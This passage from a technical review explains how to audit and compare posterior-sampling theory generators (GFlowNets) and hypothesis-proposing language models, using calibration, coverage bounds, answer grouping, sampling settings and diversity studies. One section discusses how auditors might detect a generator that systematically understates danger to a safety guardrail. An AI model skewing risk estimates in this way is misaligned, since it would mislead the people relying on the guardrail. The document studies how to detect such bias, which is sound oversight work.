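Exact answers are rarer for larger problems. For 11 proteins measured under several experimental conditions, an earlier team had computed the exact probability of each link (the edge marginals), but not the full distribution over graphs. Deleu and colleagues report how well each method's marginals separate the links in a reference graph from other possible links, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact marginals scored 0.816, those from their GFlowNet 0.700 and those from a Markov chain 0.665. Methods with the same marginals would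 get the same score, so neither approximation matched the exact marginals, unless the earlier team used a different prior or scoring.

Shen and colleagues tested GFlowNets on larger spaces of molecules, DNA strings and other objects that were still small enough to list in full. They compared the average score of a generator's samples with the average under the target. Generators trained with trajectory balance reached the target average on three of five tasks. On the fourth, with 65,536 DNA strings, they reached 98.0 percent of the target average after drawing 800,000 samples, about 12 times the number of strings. On the fifth, with about a million strings, they reached only 78.3 percent. Shen and colleagues conclude that the main practical difficulty is stopping a GFlowNet from returning low-scoring objects too often.

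D has this fault, and it shows in the average score, which is 5.6 instead of the correct 6.0 in the four-theory example. But C's average is 6.5, so C looks better than a perfect generator, and a generator that always returned T2 would average exactly 6.0. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a generator can match the target's average without matching its distribution.

Their combination of three changes to training raised the result on the 65,536-string task to the target average within about 4,600 rounds but lowered the result on the million-string task to 73 percent. Investigators whose generator returns weak theories too often therefore can't assume that a fix that worked on another problem will work on theirs.

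### From training error to accuracy

Developers usually monitor training error, so it would be convenient if a low error guaranteed an accurate generator. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, prove a guarantee that depends on which paths the training visits. For trajectory balance it is

KL divergence in both directions, added ≤ c × √(K × average squared error)

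Here c is the sum of the absolute differences between the generator's probability for each path and the target's, and is at most 2. K measures coverage and is the largest value, for any path, of its share of those differences divided by its share of the training samples.

Suppose D trains on its own samples. The differences add up to 0.18, and T4 accounts for half of them but only 19 percent of the training samples, so K is 2.63. The average squared error is 0.086, and the bound is also 0.086, compared with a true value of 0.067. For C, T3 accounts for half of the differences but none of the training samples, so K is infinite and the bound places no limit on the error, even though the error recorded in training is zero.

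Calculating c or K requires knowing the posterior, so we can't use the formula to certify a real generator. But it does explain why two generators with equally low training errors can differ, and why investigators should ask where the training samples came from. Similarly, in Yu's analysis in *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025), the number of samples needed for training grows with the largest ratio between a path's probability under the target and its probability in training. If training visits T3 once in 1,000 paths, that ratio is 200. Hu and colleagues point out that Yu's training objectives differ from the usual squared logarithm, so the exact rate may not carry over.

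Training can also stop improving before the generator is accurate. Hu and colleagues divide the remaining imbalance into a part that small changes to the network's weights could correct and a part that such changes could not, and training responds only to the first. The second is zero if the model stores a separate adjustable number for every step, but may not be zero for a neural network that uses the same weights for many theories.

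Investigators can test directly for computational error by giving both generators more computation. They can train the generators for longer, enlarge the networks and widen the exploration, changing one thing at a time. If longer training leaves the gap unchanged but a larger network narrows it, the original network was probably too small. Investigators should repeat the ratio check after each change, because generators can also become more alike by making the same mistake.

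### Simulation-based calibration

For larger theories, nobody can compute the exact posterior for the real data. *Simulation-based calibration* instead tests the generator on artificial data for which the investigators know the true theory. They draw a theory at random from the prior, simulate a dataset from it, run the generator on that dataset, and compare its output with the original theory. They repeat this many times.

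The test works because the investigators drew the true theory from the prior and then drew the data from that theory's likelihood. Given the data, the true theory is therefore a random draw from the posterior. If the generator samples the posterior correctly, its draws should have the same distribution as the true theory. For a quantity such as the strength of a causal link, the investigators can take 99 draws from the generator and count how many fall below the true value. Across simulations, every count from 0 to 99 should be equally likely. If very low and very high counts are too common, the generator's output varies too little, and if middling counts are too common, it varies too much. A statement should be true in about 30 percent of the simulations where the generator gives it a marginal probability of 0.30.

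This test can reveal a theory that every generator misses, because the true theory is drawn from the prior and not from another generator's output. In the illustrative example, T3 has a prior probability of 2/9, so it would be the true theory in about 22 percent of simulations. A generator that never returned T3 would miss it each time, and 20 simulations would include at least one such miss more than 99 percent of the time. A theory with a prior probability of one in a million would almost never be drawn, so the test would be unlikely to reveal that the generators miss it.

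A generator that ignores the data and samples from the prior also passes the test as described, because the true theory came from the prior too. Investigators can detect this by comparing how well the true theory and the generated theories fit the simulated data. The true theory will usually fit better than random draws from the prior, but it should be equally likely to hold any rank among draws from the posterior.

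Calibration can require a lot of computation. DINGO accepts new data without retraining, so its developers could run thousands of simulations with little computation. A GFlowNet trained for a single dataset must be retrained for each simulated dataset, so 100 simulations take 100 training runs. Calibration also measures how a recipe behaves over many datasets, so it can miss a fault in a single run. If C missed T3 because of an unlucky random start on the real data, other runs of the recipe might pass every simulation, and C itself would still need the ratio check.

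### Judging theories with a separate estimator

In the 2026 Scientist AI design, the Predictor judges the Explainer's proposals, so it can give less weight to a weak explanation that the Explainer proposes too often. A system with D as its proposer and an accurate estimator as its judge could lower T4 from 0.19 to the correct 0.10.

Missing theories are harder to deal with. Suppose C is the proposer and the estimator supplies only target scores, which are 8 for T1, 6 for T2 and 2 for T4. Dividing these by their total gives 0.50, 0.375 and 0.125. These are C's original probabilities, so the estimator's scores confirm C's 0.125 probability of harm.

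An estimator that supplies actual probabilities can do better. It would give the three theories 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10, which leaves 0.20 unaccounted for. The estimator can't weigh T3 if nobody proposes it, but the gap shows that something is missing. In the design by Bengio and colleagues, a user could check the gap by asking for the probability that none of the three theories is true. T4 contributes 0.10 to the probability of harm, and the missing theories could add anything from 0 to 0.20, so the total lies between 0.10 and 0.30. A guardrail with a limit of 0.25 should block the action, because the risk could exceed that limit.

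Bengio and colleagues also reduce the chance of omitting an explanation by requiring the Explainer to propose, for any claim made in a dataset document, that the claim is true. A theory that someone has already written down is therefore harder to miss than a new one. The Predictor can also answer a question directly, without the Explainer. If its direct answer were 0.30 but its average over the proposed explanations were 0.125, auditors would have a reason to look for a missing explanation. The direct answer could be wrong, though, because it comes from a neural network that Bengio and colleagues describe as potentially incoherent and unreliable on unfamiliar questions.

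The estimator needs its own comparison between training runs, because two systems that share one estimator may agree as a result of its errors. Separately trained estimators should evaluate the same proposals, so that any difference between their outputs comes from the estimators.

### What agreement and unexplained differences mean

Generators that agree after all these checks may still miss the same peak. If ten independent training runs all find the same peaks, investigators can be 95 percent confident only that the chance of another run finding a new peak is below 26 percent. This bound applies only to peaks that the recipe can find.

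A stronger test uses theories from outside the recipe, such as those from an older sampler, a generator with a different design, or a scientist in the field. Investigators can score such a theory without knowing the posterior, then compare the score with the generators' normalising constant. If every generator has learned a constant of 16, none returns T3, and T3 scores 4, then the generators are missing at least 4/(16 + 4), or 20 percent, of the posterior.

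If the generators still differ and no check explains why, the next step is to look for a pattern across many questions. A single unexplained gap is weak evidence of the coordinated underestimates of danger that worry Bengio and colleagues, because ordinary errors also produce gaps, and half of those will make an action look safer. If a generator understated danger on all 20 of 20 independent questions, chance would be a poor explanation, because unbiased errors would do this about once in a million times.

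However, questions about the same theories are not independent. C understates the danger on every question where T3 predicts harm, so 20 such questions are evidence of only one fault. To tell this fault from a general tendency to understate danger, investigators can include questions where T3 predicts no harm but another theory does. If an action does harm only under T1, for example, A puts the probability of harm at 0.40 and C puts it at 0.50, so C overstates the danger. Adding T3 with its proper weight corrects both kinds of error. A generator that understated danger for some other reason would do so on both kinds of question, and adding T3 would not remove the pattern.

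A difference that consistently runs in one direction can still have an ordinary cause. Yu argues that a GFlowNet's errors accumulate as it builds a theory step by step, which makes long theories harder to learn accurately. If theories that predict harm tend to have more causal links, and so be longer, a generator that handles long theories badly could appear to be biased about harm. Investigators can test this by comparing theories of the same length that do and don't predict harm. They can control for other features in the same way, such as how often a theory came up in training.

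Retraining the generator with the same recipe but new random starting weights helps to locate the cause. If the pattern disappears, it was probably an accident of one run. If it returns in the same direction every time, the cause is more likely to be something the runs share, such as the data, the scoring network or the design of the generator. Replacing these one at a time can show which matters. Even a pattern that survives every replacement would not establish that the generator has a goal, but it would justify keeping the generator away from decisions where an error in that direction could do harm.

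## Comparing language models that propose hypotheses

The checks in the previous section rely on a target score. Researchers also ask ordinary language models to propose hypotheses, but these models usually have no target score because nobody has stated a prior or likelihood for them.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability that the model will write the whole text, not the probability that the theory in it is true. A popular explanation that experiments have refuted may come up more often than a correct one that few people have written about.

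Suppose one model names a particular gene as the cause of a disease in 60 percent of its answers, and another does so in 20 percent. This difference doesn't show that either model is wrong, because the two have no shared target and each may be doing what its training rewarded. To show that, an auditor needs other evidence, such as an experiment on the gene. If both models were theory generators with a shared posterior, the difference alone would show that at least one was wrong.

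### Training a language model to sample a posterior

The exact comparison becomes possible again if developers give a language model a target. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) did this with GFlowNet training in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*. In one of their examples, a story begins "The cat was hungry" and ends "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry", and the model has to supply the middle. "She ate a mouse" is one explanation of the ending. Its target score is the probability the original language model assigns to the complete story. GFlowNet training adjusts a copy of the model until it writes each middle with probability proportional to its score.

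Hu and colleagues also tested the method on a problem with a known answer, asking a model for a random whole number between 0 and 100. The original model's distribution had a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 3.37 nats from uniform, about the same as choosing evenly among three or four numbers. Ordinary reward-based training taught the model to give valid numbers but left the distribution highly skewed, because every valid number received the same reward. GFlowNet training reduced the divergence to 0.0000975. If that figure comes from the 512,000 numbers they plot, a perfectly uniform generator would show about the same divergence by chance.

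On harder tasks, Hu and colleagues measured usefulness instead. After training on 50 worked examples and 1,000 further problems, the GFlowNet version solved 95 percent of sums with three numbers, compared with 72 percent for a model trained to imitate worked examples. This result doesn't show how closely the model matched the posterior over lines of reasoning. The largest models had 6 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues also note that the method doesn't correct false beliefs in the original model.

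As with the scoring networks, two models trained this way share a target only if the same frozen language model scores their theories. When they share a target, an auditor can use the ratio check from the previous section.

### Repeating the prompt and grouping the answers

For ordinary language models, the auditor has to work from the answers alone. They give each model the same prompt many times, in a new conversation each time so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. They then sort the answers into groups that propose the same theory and compare how often each model's answers fall into each group. The variation between repeated batches from one model is the baseline for judging differences between models.

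For example, suppose a theory appears in 22 of 100 answers from one model, in 18 of another 100 from the same model, and in 6 of 100 from a second model. The first model's two batches differ by 4 percentage points, while the models differ by 14 (20% versus 6%), or about 3.8 standard errors. Sampling noise is therefore a poor explanation for the difference between the models. But comparing batches measures only sampling noise, not how much the theory's frequency would change if either model were trained a second time, or which frequency the evidence supports.

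Grouping is the hardest step because one theory can appear in many wordings. In 2023, Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed grouping answers by *mutual entailment*, where two answers belong together if each follows from the other. A second language model usually judges entailment. *Semantic entropy* is the entropy of the group frequencies.

Mutual entailment is a strict standard for long answers. "The compound blocks a liver enzyme and raises blood pressure" entails "The compound blocks a liver enzyme", but not vice versa, so the two go into separate groups. If every answer contains a detail that the others lack, each forms its own group, and two identical models appear to have nothing in common. One solution is to check whether each answer entails a statement from a fixed panel, such as "The compound blocks a liver enzyme". This requires entailment in only one direction,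 and the share of answers that entail the statement estimates how often the model asserts it.

Errors in grouping can hide a difference between generators or create one. Suppose the judge wrongly merges T1 and T3 in the illustrative example. The sound generator A then has groups with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, while C, which never returns T3, has 0.50, 0.375 and 0.125. The largest gap between A and C falls from 0.20 to 0.10, and C no longer appears to miss anything. If instead A and B, which are both sound, word T1 differently and the judge treats the two wordings as separate theories, A and B appear to differ by 0.40.

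Entropy is just as sensitive. Merging T1 and T3 lowers A's entropy from 1.28 to 0.90 nats, while splitting T1 into two equally common wordings raises it to 1.56.

Different methods of grouping language models' answers can give very different results, as a dispute over metaphors shows. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models 50 times each for a metaphor about time, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed answers from 43 of the models in Jiang and colleagues' wider study. One clustering method found 42 groups, another found five and a third suggested four. When a language model instead labelled what each answer compared time to, 90.2 percent mentioned a river and 3.3 percent mentioned weaving.

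Even when diversity is measured from labels, the result depends on which answers are included. In a separate set of 750 answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected themselves, the labels were as varied as 6.2 equally common metaphors would be. Excluding answers that offered several metaphors to choose from reduced this figure to 1.9.

Auditors should therefore fix the grouping rule before they see the results and hide from the judge which model wrote each answer. Repeating the comparison with a stricter rule and a looser one also helps, because a difference that appears under only one rule may come from the grouping.

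### Temperature and other sampling settings

Two copies of one model can give different distributions if their settings differ. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. An idealised version would square and rescale the probabilities of whole theories, like the earlier generator that samples in proportion to the square of the target score (second row below).

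| Illustrative setting | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior, unchanged | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| Squared, whole theories | 0.533 | 0.300 | 0.133 | 0.033 | 0.167 |
| Squared at each step | 0.541 | 0.304 | 0.124 | 0.031 | 0.155 |
| Squared, with four wordings of T1 | 0.222 | 0.500 | 0.222 | 0.056 | 0.278 |
| Least likely theories removed (top-p of 0.9) | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.222 |

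The total variation between the first two rows is 0.13, more than the 0.09 between A and the faulty generator D. An auditor who ran a sound model at two temperatures could easily conclude that one copy was faulty.

Real software changes each token's probabilities separately. Hu and colleagues describe this as an approximation, used because sampling whole texts at a low temperature is intractable. The third row shows the effect for the earlier construction, where T1 and T2 share a first step with probability 0.7. Squaring and rescaling raises that probability to 0.845 and T1's share of the branch from 0.571 to 0.64, so T1's overall probability is their product, 0.541. The error is small here, but a long text involves hundreds of such steps.

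Temperature also acts on texts, not on their meanings. Suppose a model writes T1 in four wordings, each with probability 0.10, and every other theory in only one. Squaring these probabilities leaves T1 with 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 before rescaling, compared with 0.09 for T2. T2 becomes the most common theory, although T1 has the highest posterior probability.

Another common setting, *top-p*, keeps only the most likely options, adding them in order until their probabilities total at least p. If it acted on whole theories with p set to 0.9, it would remove T4 completely. An auditor who didn't know about the setting might report that the model can't produce T4.

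### Prompts and preference training

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured how much the wording of a prompt affects models' responses. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 repetitions of each, and divided the variance in the results by source.

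| Source of variance | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repetition of the same prompt | 11% | 34% |

For originality, the prompt mattered nearly as much as the model, so an auditor who gave two models different prompts could mistake the effect of the prompt for a difference between the models. A careful comparison gives both models the same prompt in several wordings. The 12 percent for combinations means that some prompts suited some models better than others, so a difference found with one wording may shrink or reverse with another.

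The repetitions in this study separate sampling noise from other sources of variation. However, Haase and colleagues used each provider's default settings, so the repetitions can't separate the effect of a model from the effect of its settings. They used the defaults partly because temperature affects each model differently, so giving every model the same temperature would not make them equivalent.

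Some prompts directly change how varied the answers are. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for startling imagery, or for a metaphor other than the one most language models would choose, lowered the share of the most common idea from 48 percent to about 35 percent. These figures exclude answers that a labelling model couldn't classify, which rose from 20 percent of all answers to between 39 and 45 percent. The number of distinct ideas didn't change significantly.

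Training can narrow a model's answers before anyone chooses a prompt. After a language model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further to give answers people prefer. Suppose raters like T1's confident tone, and this training makes T1 four times as likely relative to the other theories. T1's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.73, and the probability of harm falls from 0.30 to 0.14, even though the evidence has not changed. More training of this kind would not restore the original probabilities.

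This is consistent with earlier studies cited by Haase and colleagues, which suggest that models with extensive preference training may produce more consistent but less varied output than models without it. An auditor who compares a model from before this training with one from after it can therefore expect a difference in variety.

### How similar different models' answers are

Jiang and colleagues put 100 open-ended questions to the 25 models and measured the similarity of the answers with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Identical texts have a similarity of 1. When one model answered the same question 50 times, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

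For comparison, randomly paired answers had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. But most of these pairs answered different questions, so this baseline separates texts on the same topic from texts on unrelated topics and can't show whether two answers to the same question contain the same idea. The current version of the paper describes it as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter baseline from pairs of answers that respond to the same question with different ideas. These pairs have a median similarity of about 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceed 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61 percent above 0.8, under a sampling setting that should increase variety. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but the share above 0.8 that Jiang and colleagues reported is still two to three times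 the baseline.

The stricter baseline distinguishes repeated ideas from similarity due to a shared topic and format. It can't remove a writing style that all the models share, because the baseline answers also come from models. It also can't show whether people would give more varied answers. They might not, since "time is a river" is an old human metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them.

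High similarity between models' hypotheses is a fault only if the evidence supports more variety than the models show. Even a human baseline would not settle whether it does. If the data strongly favour one theory, sound generators should nearly always propose it, and a group of people with more varied answers would be less accurate.

### When one answer is correct

Disagreement between models is easier to interpret when a question has a single correct answer. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, studied five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including factual questions and translation. Their score for a model is

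disagreement = (average similarity among its own answers) − (average similarity to other models' answers)

A model that repeats one answer looks certain even if the answer is wrong. Hamidieh and colleagues found that among the answers models repeated most consistently, wrong ones had higher disagreement scores than right ones. The score was most informative on tasks with only one correct answer. An open scientific question may have several defensible answers, so a high score there is much weaker evidence of an error.

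The score also depends on which model the auditor starts from. If similarity is 1 for matching theories and 0 otherwise, A's similarity to itself is 0.30 and its similarity to C is 0.325, so A's score against C is −0.025. C's similarity to itself is 0.406, so its score against A is 0.081. A varied model can therefore get a negative score against a narrower one. The two scores average 0.028, which is the between-generator term from the earlier split of the disagreement rate.

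Hamidieh and colleagues' formula also counts each answer's match with itself. With ten answers, this raises A's similarity to itself from 0.30 to 0.37 on average, so A would appear to differ from its exact copy B by 0.07. That is nearly as large as C's score of 0.081 against A.

### Sixteen models and one model repeated

Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, chose a task with several defensible answers. They wrote 15 short descriptions of invented psychotherapy patients and asked 16 models from ten families to interpret each one. Every model picked a therapeutic framework from a list of ten and wrote 600 to 800 words. Each model did this 30 times per patient, with the order of the list changed, and the team analysed 7,082 texts.

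They measured variety with the *Vendi Score*, which starts from a table of similarities between every pair of texts. The table's eigenvalues show how the variation divides among independent directions. Scaling the eigenvalues to sum to 1 and taking the exponential of their entropy gives an effective number of texts. For sixteen texts, the score ranges from 1 if they are identical to 16 if they have no similarity.

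The 16 models averaged 1.69. Sixteen texts by a single model about one patient averaged 1.43, so using different models added 0.26. The single-model texts came from runs with different list orders, while the 16 models in each run saw the same order. The varying order inflates the 1.43, so 0.26 is a lower bound on how much the differences between models contribute.

The score isn't a count of theories, so it doesn't show that the models offered fewer than two. Texts about one patient in one format resemble each other whatever they conclude. Suppose that texts with different ideas have a similarity of 0.70, as with the metaphors, though the correct figure for long psychotherapy texts may be different. If eight models proposed one idea and eight proposed another, in identical words within each group, the eigenvalues would be 0.85 and 0.15 and the score would be 1.53. Sixteen entirely different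 ideas would score only 3.9.

On average, about 11 of the 16 models in a run (69 percent) declared the most common framework, and about five declared something else. Vega-Barbas and colleagues found that runs with more agreement on the framework had only slightly lower Vendi Scores.

The single-model baseline shows how much variety a panel adds beyond one model's repeated answers, but it can't explain why the panel adds little. Models with similar training may have converged on one way of writing about patients, or the descriptions may support fewer interpretations than their author intended. Vega-Barbas and colleagues cite a study that traces such narrowing to the data used in later training, but their own design can't distinguish between the two explanations.

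To look for a sign that the variety was warranted, they compared seven descriptions meant to allow several interpretations with six that one shared framework was supposed to interpret poorly. The seven should have produced more varied texts, but they scored 1.675, slightly less than the 1.695 for the six. Either the score doesn't detect this kind of openness or the labels, which no independent therapist had checked, are wrong.

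Which model stood out depended on the others in the panel, so an outlier is not necessarily a faulty model. In an earlier test with three models, GPT-4o was furthest from the rest in 67 percent of runs, but in the panel of 16 models it was furthest in 20 percent.

A few broken outputs can also distort a comparison. The team removed 78 texts, about 1 percent of the total, because they were error fragments, repeated themselves endlessly or were in the wrong language. Removing them cut the residual variance, which neither the model nor the patient explained, by 92 percent.

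### Research ideas and the papers behind them

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) adds a human baseline by comparing research ideas from people and models, each tied to a small set of related papers. The models' ideas covered a substantially narrower range and more often combined existing work. This held across model families and scientific fields.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found a smaller gap in variety between AI and human product ideas when it pooled models. A set of 100 ideas, 25 from each of four companies' models, was almost as varied as a human set. This seems to conflict with the small gain from 16 models on the psychotherapy task, but the studies used different tasks and measures of variety.

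A human baseline can show that models propose a narrower range of hypotheses than people do, but not how much of the human range the evidence warrants. A set of human ideas usually comes from many people with different knowledge and interests, so its variety includes differences between people. A pool of models is therefore a closer match to it than repeated answers from one model.

The papers a model receives also affect how varied its ideas are. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, generated 45,000 ideas with ten models on 15 machine-learning topics. For each topic, they supplied either several sets of eight papers, chosen by one of five methods, or no papers. Ideas based on one set were 5.6 to 17.9 percent less varied than ideas without papers. For four of the five methods, ideas pooled from different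 sets were 10.2 to 18.1 percent more varied than ideas without papers.

Two models that search for their own papers may propose different hypotheses because they have read different papers. For theory generators, this counts as a difference in data. Giving both models the same papers removes this cause, and running one model on several sets of papers shows how large its effect is.

The papers also need to be in the same order. Wang and colleagues removed one paper at a time and measured how much the model's token probabilities changed. Even after they shuffled the papers, the first one in the list accounted for 22 to 35 percent of the measured influence, compared with the 12.5 percent expected if every paper had equal influence.

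These effects can change when a developer updates a model. Across four model families, supplying papers slightly increased the average variety of ideas in the 2025 versions and slightly decreased it in the 2026 versions, mainly because the newer models gave more varied ideas without papers. Auditors should therefore record the exact version of each model and repeat the baseline after an update.

### Finding the questions that separate two models

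Repeating every prompt many times takes a lot of compute when an auditor doesn't know where two models differ. *PromptSplit* (Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia, 2026) describes a way to search a large set of prompts for differences first. The method converts each prompt and each answer into an embedding and combines the two, so that two examples count as similar only if both their prompts and their answers are similar. It then summarises each model's examples in a matrix and subtracts one matrix from the other. The largest eigenvalues of the result point to groups of similar prompts that the two models answer differently.

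Lotfian and colleagues tested PromptSplit on a case with a known answer. They used images of coloured and grey digits for 20 prompts and swapped the colours for ten of them, and PromptSplit identified those ten. They then compared the language models Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 on 20,000 factual questions. Questions about actors and about US presidents were two of the groups that stood out. In the paper's examples, Qwen 3 answered "Morgan Freeman" to four different questions about who played a character. Gemma 3 named a different person each time, and neither model got any of the four right.

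PromptSplit can show where two models differ without showing which is right. It compares only two models at a time and requires the same mix of prompts for both. It also depends on the embeddings, so it may miss the difference between two answers that differ only in one crucial word, such as "not".

PromptSplit doesn't need many answers to each prompt, because it pools similar prompts, which averages out much of the sampling noise. Some noise remains, so the largest eigenvalue won't be zero even for two identical models. An auditor can estimate this noise by having one model answer all the prompts twice and running PromptSplit on the two sets of answers. Groups of prompts that are well above that level are worth repeating many times with each model.
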